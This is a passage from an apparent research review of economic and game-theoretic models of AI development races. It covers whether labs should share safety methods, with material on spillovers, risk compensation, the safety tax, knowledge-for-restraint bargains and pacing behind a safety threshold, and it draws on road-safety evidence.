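This suggests that labs should run joint programmes on general safety questions, such as how to detect deception in any large model, before they pool work tied to a single product. A joint programme on safety features whose benefits barely spill over to other labs could become an agreement to spend less on them, especially if the labs had been using those features to compete for customers.

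### Contests in which spending helps the rival

The firms in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model share a market, but a race may have only one winner. In *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2009) study contests in which whoever spends the most wins and one player's spending can change the other's payoff. In the basic version, an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each bids a random amount between zero and the full value of the prize, and the average bid is half that value.

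In slides on the same model, Baye and colleagues add a spillover to an innovation contest, so that each firm's research spending also benefits its rival. If the benefit is the same whether the rival wins or loses, neither firm changes its spending, though both are better off. If the winner benefits more than the loser, both firms spend more. For example, if each unit of a firm's spending is worth half a unit more to its rival when the rival wins than when it loses, average spending rises from 50% to 59% of the value of the prize.

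The same distinction explains the results of the small model. When only the winner can cause a catastrophe, only the winner benefits from the other developer's safety knowledge, so a spillover makes winning more attractive and developers race harder. When either developer can cause one, the loser benefits too, and small spillovers don't change how hard they race. The analogy is loose because Baye and colleagues consider one kind of spending that both wins the contest and helps the rival, whereas developers choose between racing and safety.

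In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, Betto and Thomas (2021) model a contest between unequal players in which the value of the prize can depend on both players' efforts in almost any way. They show that a player with higher costs sometimes earns more than its opponent, and that lowering an underdog's costs can make it worse off once its opponent responds. A developer that is behind might therefore have reason to refuse help that would make its development cheaper. However, the model has no accidents, so it leaves out the main benefit of receiving a safety method.

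### The least careful developer and the best method

The small model adds the two developers' safety work together, but safety may not combine that way. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares the usual sum with two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. AI Impacts (2016) gives the example of defence against a large asteroid, where one country's success would protect everyone.

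Hirshleifer finds that people fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule than when everyone's efforts are added together, and further short under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection depends on the weakest link, so nobody can free ride on a stronger one. Any effort below the largest is wasted under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed these predictions, but they tested contributions to a public good, not a race.

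Adding these rules to the small model shows how much the benefit of sharing depends on them.

| What determines the winner's safety | Spending on safety | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Its own effort only (no sharing) | 67% each | 67% |
| The sum of both efforts (full spillover) | 50% each | 100% |
| The larger of the two efforts (best shot) | 59% by one, none by the other | 59% |
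| The smaller of the two efforts (weakest link) | Equal, at most 67% each | At most 67% |

Under the best-shot rule, sharing makes a catastrophe more likely than secrecy does. This rule could apply if both developers would have discovered much the same method, so that combining their work added nothing. If neither developer chooses at random, one does all the safety work and has only a 29% chance of winning, while the other puts everything into racing. Developers that plan to share should divide up the problems first, because otherwise each has a reason to wait for the other to solve them.

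Under the weakest-link rule, the developers could both spend 67% on safety, but they could also get stuck at any lower level, because neither gains by being more careful than the other. Communication can help. Varian shows that if players choose one after another under this rule, they settle on the highest of these levels, since the first knows that the second will match it. A lab that visibly raised its standards could then bring a rival up with it, whereas under the usual rule, where safety depends on the sum of their efforts, it might encourage the rival to do less. Even 67% is well below full safety. Voluntary effort reaches the ideal level in Varian's weakest-link case with identical players, but developers in a race fall short of it because each also wants to win.

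Real races probably combine these rules. If any lab could cause a catastrophe, the least careful one may account for most of the danger. A safety method then does the most good there, provided the lab uses it. But a discovery that any lab could copy cheaply is closer to the best-shot case, where it matters more that someone has the money and motive to make the discovery.

### When the winner and loser share responsibility for safety

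*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the race model of Armstrong and colleagues so that the loser also affects the risk of disaster. For example, a lagging state might run dangerous tests before the race ends. Overall safety is γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between one half and 1. The race becomes less safe as the loser's weight, 1 − γ, increases.

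The effect is easiest to calculate when neither state knows its own capability. With enmity e, each state's safety is 1 − e(1 − γ) times what it would be if only the winner mattered, as long as it stays below the maximum. An equal split (γ = 0.5) reduces safety to 55% of that level at an enmity of 0.9, but only to 90% at an enmity of 0.2.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call the main cause a public-good effect. A state that takes more care slows only itself down, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins. They cite a parallel in environmental policy, where states have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985 because a larger share of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays at home.

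A second effect increases the danger when states know their own capability but not their rival's. Weaker states become more careful because their choices now matter even if they lose, so the riskiest states are moderately strong ones, which are more likely to win than weak ones.

This seems to contradict the small model, where using a rival's safety work made the winner safer. The results differ because the two models weight the developers' safety efforts differently. In the small model the weights add up to 1 + k, because the winner gains knowledge from its rival without losing any of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues use weights that add up to 1, so a larger role for the loser means a smaller one for the winner. If each developer's effort had a weight of one half in the small model, safety spending would fall from 67% to 50%, as it does under a full spillover, but the chance of avoiding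 a catastrophe would also fall to 50%. Sharing responsibility can therefore reduce precautions as much as sharing knowledge does, but raise the risk of catastrophe instead of lowering it.

In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that if losers can also cause a disaster, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable developers and give them reasons not to shirk, "for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader". They don't model this sharing, and they warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own. Their suggestion still fits the publishing condition, because making a rival safer is more valuable when that rival is more likely to win.

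It is less clear who would supply the knowledge. In the one-way version of the small model, the recipient became safer and the overall risk fell, but the developer that gave its work away weakened its own position in the race. A rival with high enmity would probably refuse to share, even if sharing the method revealed nothing else. A publicly funded research institute would not have this problem because it isn't competing, though the leader could still respond to its help by moving resources from safety into racing.

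## Why safer methods can lead rivals to take more risk

A shared safety method can backfire through risk compensation as well as free riding. In risk compensation, a developer adopts the method, finds that a system it had been holding back is now less dangerous, and deploys it.

People sometimes call this moral hazard, but economists use that term more narrowly, for the extra risk that arises when insured people change their behaviour in ways the insurer can't detect. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, trace the term to the nineteenth-century insurance industry. The owner of an insured building, for example, may decide not to pay for fire protection. Insurance moves the cost of a fire to someone else without making a fire less likely, so any carelessness it causes adds to the danger. A safety method, by contrast, makes a given action less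 dangerous. The extra risk people then take may cancel some or all of that gain, or outweigh it.

The case for publishing is weaker if the rival responds by taking more risk, even if this offsets only part of the safety gain. Suppose that, in the even race used earlier, the rival's response cancelled half of its safety improvement. The largest acceptable leak would then fall by as much as if there were a 50% chance that the rival never adopted the method. Deploying a more capable system would also make the rival more likely to win, which would use up part of the leak that was still acceptable.

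### How a safety gain can disappear

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present an online tool for exploring this problem in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with them, introduces it by asking how the following could happen. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems with human values with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

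In the model, each developer faces a curve that gives the highest performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. The breakthrough shifts the whole curve, so a developer can get the same performance with less risk or more performance with the same risk. A developer that doesn't take the extra performance will fall behind rivals that do.

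A simple calculation, which is separate from their model, shows how the gain can vanish completely. Suppose that a system with performance p causes an accident with probability cp, so a safer method means a lower c. The payoffs are the same as in the small model of free riding, and each of the two developers wins in proportion to its p. If its rival's performance is p′, a developer's expected payoff is

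p/(p + p′) × (1 − cp).

When the two developers are evenly matched, increasing p by 1% raises a developer's chance of winning by about 0.5% and lowers the chance of avoiding an accident, 1 − cp, by cp/(1 − cp)%, both relative to their current values. These effects balance when 1 − cp = 2cp, so the accident risk, cp, is one third.

The risk of an accident doesn't depend on c, the safety of the technology. If a new method halves c, both developers double their performance, neither becomes more likely to win, and the winner still causes an accident a third of the time. If a safe loss is worth half as much as a win, the risk is 20% instead of 33%, but it still doesn't depend on c.

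The opposite happened in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a method that halved the performance lost to safety led teams to double their safety, because a careless team gained less of an advantage by cutting corners. In the calculation above, a lower c makes cutting corners more rewarding, because each percentage point of accident risk yields more performance. A method that lets a careful system compete is therefore less vulnerable to risk compensation than one that makes the most advanced systems somewhat less dangerous.

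### The performance boundary

A safer method lowers the accident risk once it is too costly for developers to build anything more capable. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Suppose c starts at 1, so both developers choose a performance of 0.33, and neither can build a system with a performance above 0.5. Reducing c by up to a third has no effect on the accident risk, because the developers respond by building more capable systems. They are then at the boundary, so any further reduction in c lowers the risk. The risk falls to 25% when c is half its original value and to 12.5% when c is a quarter of it.

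Safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, since careless developers are probably already at the boundary. More careful developers still have room to take more risk, and a small safety improvement may tempt them to do so. Modeling Cooperation concludes that only the largest improvements are certain to help for them. The boundary could also move if a safety method led researchers to new technologies. The group expects that developers at the boundary would then take somewhat more risk, but the increase would probably be smaller than among developers far from it.

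A safety method that stops working above a certain level of capability can give developers a reason not to go past that level. Suppose a method halves the accident risk of systems up to 20% more capable than today's but does nothing beyond that. In the calculation above, both developers would stop at the limit, because going further would immediately double their accident risk. The risk would fall from 33% to 20%, whereas a method with no such limit would leave it at 33%.

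### A race between a leader and a laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines risk compensation in a race that unfolds over time. Two states want the military or political advantage of being first to use a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. Each state sees the other's level and then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait.

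A state that deploys can do so fully, using the most capable version its knowledge allows, or cautiously, using a version one level below. The cautious version is less likely to work, but the state understands it better, so it is also less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has no cautious version, so it can only deploy fully or wait. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk of an accident.

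If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both receive −1 if there is a disaster. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, e is enmity. Here it is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In the main example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. Each cautious deployment has a 5% risk of disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe vary the risk of each full deployment and look for stable strategies, meaning that neither state would gain by changing its own.

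If a full deployment has less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states always deploy fully. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits because deploying technology it barely understands is no longer worth the risk. The leader deploys the cautious version, but both would deploy fully if the laggard caught up. Above about 20%, both wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the cautious version.

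The leader stops deploying the cautious version at 20%, even though that version is as safe as before, because the leader now has less to fear from a rival catching up. A tie would lead to two cautious deployments instead of two reckless ones, so the leader is more willing to wait in the hope of mastering the technology first.

The settings in the example are enough to calculate the chance that the race ends in disaster. The table also includes the draft's comparison case, a more hostile race in which enmity is 0.6.

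| Risk of disaster from each full deployment | Chance the race ends in disaster (enmity 0.3) | Chance the race ends in disaster (enmity 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

Suppose researchers reduce the risk from a full deployment from 25% to 15%, and both states learn how. In the less hostile race, the chance of disaster rises from 4% to 16%, because both states now deploy a technology they would otherwise not have deployed. Even if the method reduced that risk to 5%, the same as the cautious version's, the race would be slightly more dangerous than before.

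The leader could still have a selfish reason to spread such a method, even though it makes a shared disaster more likely. With enmity at 0.3, the leader's expected payoff is higher when both states have the method than when neither does, as long as the method cuts the risk of a full deployment from 25% to below about 8%. At about 8%, the chance of disaster is about 9%, more than twice what it was without the method, but the leader wins almost every race that doesn't end in disaster. The laggard is worse off even if the risk falls to 5%. The model can't show whether the leader would do even better by keeping the method secret, because it assumes both states always face the same accident risks.

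### Why safety gains help more when rivals are hostile

The same improvement, from 25% to 15%, makes the more hostile race safer. The chance of disaster falls from 27% to 16%, because both states were already deploying fully and have no riskier option to move to. At an enmity of 0.6, the laggard starts to wait only when a full deployment has a risk of about 31%, and tied states become cautious only at about 34%.

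In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. But a safer method can reduce caution more among friendlier rivals, because they are more careful to begin with. If enmity were 0.2 and a full deployment had a 10% risk of disaster, both states could wait until one of them had mastered the technology, and there would be no risk. If a new method cut the risk of a full deployment to 5%, they would stop waiting, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to about 5%.

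A developer gains more from making its rival safer when it doesn't much mind losing to that rival. But these are also the races where the rival is most likely to have been limiting the risks it takes, so sharing a modest safety method there could do the most harm.

In the model, a capability leak can also make the race safer. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard may gamble on it before the leader wins. Once the laggard has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the race becomes safer. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits, and helping it catch up makes the race more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against using the first case as a reason to help one great power catch another. They suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective, for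 example by creating institutions that build trust.

### When to hold a method back

They advise researchers that it is sometimes better to wait to share a safety method until it greatly reduces the risk of powerful versions of the technology. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. In 2022, they wrote that the major military powers had not fielded these weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, such as killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use while the risk was still substantial.

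They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states will choose it over a riskier one. This could be very effective in their example. If enmity is 0.3 and a full deployment has a 16% risk, both states deploy fully and the race ends in disaster 17% of the time. Cutting the risk of the cautious version from 5% to 1% makes the leader switch to it and the laggard wait, so the chance of disaster falls below 2%. But if a full deployment has a 25% risk, both states are already waiting. Halving the risk of the cautious version then achieves nothing, because the leader starts to deploy it and the chance of disaster stays at about 4%.

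If rivals are already deploying the most capable systems they can build, delaying the release of a safety method leaves those systems more dangerous than they need to be. A lab that wants to follow advice to delay must therefore know what its rivals have chosen not to deploy and how close they are to changing their minds, and rivals have good reason to hide both. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a lab was delaying to reduce risk or to keep the method for itself.

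### The safety tax

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of deploying an AI system that is aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that isn't. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build this cost into a race in which developers buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer spends X<sub>p</sub> on performance and X<sub>s</sub> on safety, its performance p and safety s are

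p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>.

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and performance, while α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. The safety tax, θ, is high when a more capable system needs much more safety work to stay equally safe. It can also be zero or negative, for instance if customers will buy a self-driving car only when it is both capable and safe.

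Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β. If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%, even though the developer does twice as much safety work. When θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%. A shared safety method that also made training cheaper would act much like a fall in the price of compute, so whether that side effect was harmful would depend on the safety tax.

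They leave the sharing of research insights to future work, but a simplified version of their model gives an idea of how much compensation to expect. Suppose two developers have one unit of compute each, α and β are 0.5, B and θ are 1, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster is no worse for a developer than losing. If a shared method doubles A from 10 to 20, each developer cuts the share of compute it uses for safety from 28% to 19%. The risk of disaster falls from 13.9% to 9.4%, but it would have fallen to 7.5% if both had kept that share at 28%. Compensation removes only about 30% of the gain here because a fixed supply of compute limits how much extra performance the developers can get.

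In the model, when the safety tax is high, subsidising compute for the more productive developer is safer than subsidising its weaker rival, because bringing the two closer together encourages both to cut corners on safety. Moderate subsidies can still be worse than none. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a small intervention can do harm where a large one of the same kind would do good. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of settings, but did not prove them mathematically.

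### Objections to the models

Much of this work is unfinished. The full text of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is a November 2022 draft labelled "preliminary". The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the paper lists no journal version, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited it as a 2022 paper in September 2026. The safety-performance tradeoff model comes from an August 2022 working paper. The related race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, has appeared in a journal.

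The table shows sudden jumps partly because each state has few choices. There are only three knowledge levels and at most two versions to choose from before mastery, so any change in a state's decision is large. A real developer has intermediate options, such as releasing a model to a few customers, removing a dangerous feature or waiting another month. It would probably respond to a slightly safer method by becoming slightly less careful, so the chance of disaster would change gradually.

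When there are several stable outcomes, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also focus on the safest one, which makes any change look worse by comparison. For example, with enmity at 0.3 and a 25% risk from each full deployment, another stable outcome is for the states to deploy fully if they tie, because each expects the other to do so. The chance of disaster is then 10% instead of 4%. A method that cut the risk of a full deployment to 9% would make this race slightly safer but the race in the table more dangerous.

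They did test some of their other assumptions. Their main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, or if there are more than two racers. The results are largely similar if even the highest knowledge level is not perfectly safe.

The strongest reason for doubt comes from Modeling Cooperation, whose members worked on the related web app. It accepts that a safety improvement can raise the total risk in the safety-performance tradeoff model, but considers this highly unlikely in practice. The improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and a particular kind of formula would have to determine the winner. In the simple calculation with c, halving c left the accident risk unchanged when the chance of winning depended on the ratio of the developers' performances, but could raise it from 10% to 55% if that chance depended on the difference between them.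 Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours restraint, though in a model where firms can respond to each other continuously.

### Evidence from road safety

Most of the real-world evidence on risk compensation concerns drivers and cyclists. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars led people to drive less carefully. According to Robertson's summary in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman claimed that safety rules saved people inside cars, but that more deaths among people outside them offset the gain. Other researchers had found that seat belts and safer designs greatly reduced deaths among people in cars.

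Seat belts can affect people outside cars only by changing how someone drives, so harm to those people is a useful test of whether belts lead drivers to take more risk. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used records from every US state between 1983 and 1997. Greater seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars but had no statistically significant effect on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cohen and Einav could reproduce some of the earlier findings of compensation, but these disappeared once they accounted for people being more likely to wear a belt when driving is dangerous.

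Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. One possible reason for the gap is compensation, in which drivers take more risk because they are wearing belts, but the study's results for people outside cars give this little support.

Other studies disagree about how much of the safety benefit drivers offset by taking more risk. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared far larger. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* is closer to Peltzman's view. It found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. Reynolds, in *A critical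 examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, finds the general evidence for such effects inconclusive. Still, the long-term record makes it unlikely that compensation usually cancels the whole benefit. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, and even a much smaller number would be a large gain.

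Drivers may be a poor guide to how AI developers behave, however. Drivers usually aren't competing for a prize, and the police enforce speed limits. Modeling Cooperation expects risk compensation to be worse when there is competition, much of the harm falls on others, and there is no regulation. All three conditions could apply to a race to build dangerous AI. On the other hand, managers may take a catastrophe that could ruin their company more seriously than drivers take the small chance of a crash on any one journey.

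People also seem to differ in how they respond. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) compared police records for 2.6 million cars in Israel in 2018. They looked at three systems that warn drivers when they leave their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Car models with these systems received roughly 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars and the distance they travelled. But the link appeared only among models whose drivers were prone to breaking traffic rules, which the researchers judged by their parking tickets.

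This conflicts with the idea of a performance boundary. In the safety-performance tradeoff model, careless developers benefit most from a safer method because they are already going as fast as they can. But the Israeli drivers who broke other rules could still go faster, and a careless AI lab may be able to as well if it can buy more compute or release its systems sooner.

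## Sharing in return for restraint, and shared safety in a race over time

A developer that expects its rival to respond to a safer method by taking more risk could share the method only in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model such a bargain between two states. The leader passes on knowledge it has already tested, and the laggard stops its own risky research. If either side cheats, both go back to racing, and no outside authority enforces the deal. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

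### How the bargain works

The two states build up knowledge of AI one step at a time. In each period, a state chooses whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. They split the benefit of what they both know, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows. Each advance at the frontier may also be a breakthrough, which ends the race, rewards the winner in every later period and does lasting harm to the loser.

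Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. The laggard gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for research, and it avoids repeating the leader's mistakes because the leader has already tested what it hands over. Accidents become about half as frequent, since one state is experimenting instead of two.

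An accident in this model is a limited harm that can happen many times, not a catastrophe that ends everything. Stafford and Trager count safe ways of operating a technology among the things a leader can share, but they don't model safety research. A method that only makes dangerous research safer is of little use to a state that has just agreed to stop that research, so the leader has to offer something the laggard can use in the work it is still allowed to do. In the publishing condition, a capability leak was a drawback of sharing, but here some of that capability is what the laggard gets in return for restraint.

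### Why the lead can be too small or too large

In the main example, a payoff one period later is worth 0.95 as much as the same payoff now. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each advance at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Accidents from a state's research harm each side by an average of 0.25 per period, and each piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period. The breakthrough adds 1 per period to the winner's payoff and takes 4 from the loser's.

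Stafford and Trager find that the deal then holds only when the leader is exactly two steps ahead. The table, calculated from their settings, shows how much each side gains by keeping the deal instead of breaking it and racing. The unit is the cost of one period's research.

| Leader's lead | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −4.1 | 3.3 | The laggard races |
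| 2 steps | 2.2 | 0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 steps | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

At any of these distances, the deal saves the laggard about 14 in research costs and accidents, while the laggard gives up about 5 or 6 in benefits from its own discoveries. The value of a chance at the breakthrough changes with distance. Racing for it is worth 11.4 to a laggard one step behind, which is enough to make the deal a bad one, but only 6.4 to a laggard two steps behind.

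The leader is tempted to keep its next discovery and everything older to itself, which would gain it about 6 because it would no longer split the benefits. Honoring the deal saves it about 2.5, mostly by preventing the laggard's accidents, and also protects it from losing the breakthrough. That protection is worth 4.1 when the leader is two steps ahead but only 2.3 when it is three steps ahead, since it would then probably win a race anyway.

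Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If losing the breakthrough carries a penalty of 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal at any distance, but the leader always prefers to stop sharing because the threat of a race no longer deters it enough.

A larger common loss also makes the deal easier to sustain. If the average accident harm rises from 0.25 to just above 0.45 and the other settings stay the same, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is, because the laggard's accidents would harm it more than withholding knowledge could benefit it. The deal then holds at any lead of two steps or more. A clear leader had little reason to publish a safety method when only the winner could cause a disaster, but it has a reason to share here because the laggard can cause accidents without winning, and the leader can end them by sharing knowledge in return for restraint.

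### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could pay the laggard to stop its research, but a single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and carry on. Regular payments can fail because the leader continues to make discoveries while the laggard doesn't, so the gap widens. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it would give up even without being paid, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying.

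The laggard would expect this and restart its research just before the payments were due to end. The leader, anticipating that, would stop paying a step earlier, which would give the laggard a reason to restart earlier still. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier step shows that the deal would fail from the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the gap never grows, so the laggard's threat to rejoin the race stays equally strong over time.

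Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can secure the laggard's restraint when money can't if ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. If discoveries are slow, the laggard can expect payments to last long enough to be worth having, and in some cases only a cash deal is possible. They add that a leader could let the laggard use its technology through an online service without revealing how it works. This would presumably have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would learn little that helped it rejoin the race.

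The laggard's continuing threat is also a drawback. If an unexpected event ends a knowledge deal, the two states are as close as ever, whereas if it ends a cash deal, the laggard is far behind and may not bother to race.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

Developers may also hold back without exchanging anything if each expects the other to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines this kind of restraint between two firms that risk a shared disaster. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows.

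Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

e<sup>αA − βB</sup>,

where α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, where both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, where both rise along with the threshold. When one firm is slightly ahead under the pacing strategy, it holds at the threshold while the other catches up.

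The result depends on the effective hazard, h, which is the constant rate of disaster that would harm racing firms as much as the changing rate they face.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

Firms that race together advance faster than the threshold by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if they had paced. If h is lower than this, the extra growth is worth more to them than safety. The higher cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Such a firm would be slowing down alone, so it would lose α for each unit of capability it forgoes, instead of α − β, and would hold back only if the danger were greater.

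People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each side whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view. They accept that a state might be right to race against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that states can influence whether their opponents do so. Between the two cutoffs, a firm does better by pacing if its rival will pace too, which fits their argument.

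In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leading firm's choice depends on what it expects to happen once its rival catches up. The firm is at the threshold with a small lead and can either race or wait there until its rival catches up. Racing is worth 0.345 times its current profit rate in future profits. If the rival will race even after catching up, waiting is worth 0.340 times that rate, so the leader races. If both firms will pace once they are level, waiting is worth 0.370 times that rate, so it waits.

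When the firms are already far above the threshold, the leader races even if it expects its rival to follow the pacing strategy. Waiting for safety knowledge to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger continued. Safety progress therefore encourages restraint more if it comes before capability is far ahead.

### Shared safety research as a faster threshold

The threshold rises on its own in this model. One could model sharing as an increase in g, though Fudenberg and Koh do not propose this. Labs that pool their findings would learn faster how to handle more capable systems, so the threshold would rise faster.

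Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and the rate of disaster is 0.6 at any distance above the threshold. If g is 0.3, the lower cutoff is 0.7, so the firms can only race. If sharing raises g to 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.5 and 1, and pacing becomes possible too. If g is 0.8, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and the firms can only pace. Under the paper's assumptions about risk, faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain or racing easier.

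Faster safety progress doesn't always rule out racing. It can in this example because the danger jumps from 0 to 0.6 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the danger instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance, the cutoffs stay well above zero however fast safety improves. This is because when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms advance, they pull away from it so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain a race if the danger grows by less than about 7.5 per unit of distance when g is 0.5. This limit falls to about 4.8 when g is 0.9 but never below 4, so if the danger grew by only 3 per unit, racing would remain possible however much safety research the firms shared.

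This is more encouraging than the models of risk compensation, where a safer method could leave the accident risk unchanged. Firms that pace also use all new safety knowledge to build more capable systems, but they stop at a level where the risk is zero, so the extra capability does no harm. The simple calculation of risk compensation had no such level.

Another difference is that firms in this model can observe and respond to each other, while the developers in that calculation chose once and simultaneously. If the firms do race, they are already at full speed (the performance boundary), so they can't respond to safer methods by going faster, and those methods lower the risk.

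In Gan's model of racing labs, faster racing cancels part of the gain from better safety research. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research, and the racing labs choose 50% when they could go as high as 95%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept that share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise the share to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For larger improvements too, faster racing cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

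Treating sharing as a higher g probably makes it look too easy, because this leaves out free riding. It also misses one of the main benefits of sharing. Both firms in the model face the same threshold, as if each could already use everything known about safety. But a less careful firm may know much less than its rival, and a shared method could make that firm safer even if the best available knowledge didn't improve.

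### Full openness and the option to pause

Bostrom worried that openness would leave the leader unable to pause. In Gan's model, however, full and immediate publication slows the labs, and the calibration is used to estimate by how much.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the critical period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
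| Arriving early doesn't help a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the slowdown under full publication happens because no lab can get ahead. The rest comes from how the risks and benefits of speed are divided. When three labs work separately, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but adds only a third of the risk that all three would add by speeding up. When they all work from the same findings, its extra research also brings its arrival forward by only a third as much as if all three had done more. Each lab then faces the same tradeoff between speed and safety as the group, so it chooses the pace they would have agreed on.

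In Gan's open case, a single lab also loses the option to pause, because it can't halt the shared frontier alone. But it doesn't need a lead to be careful, because it gains nothing by being less careful than the others.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a lab can still get ahead after everyone has published. Gan gives every lab the same computing power, fixes the share each devotes to safety at 5%, and assumes that all have an equal chance of the prize once they share their findings. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can still get ahead by taking fewer precautions, so safety falls to zero when all the teams know they are equally capable. A lab that had published everything could similarly get ahead by skipping safety tests or buying more chips.

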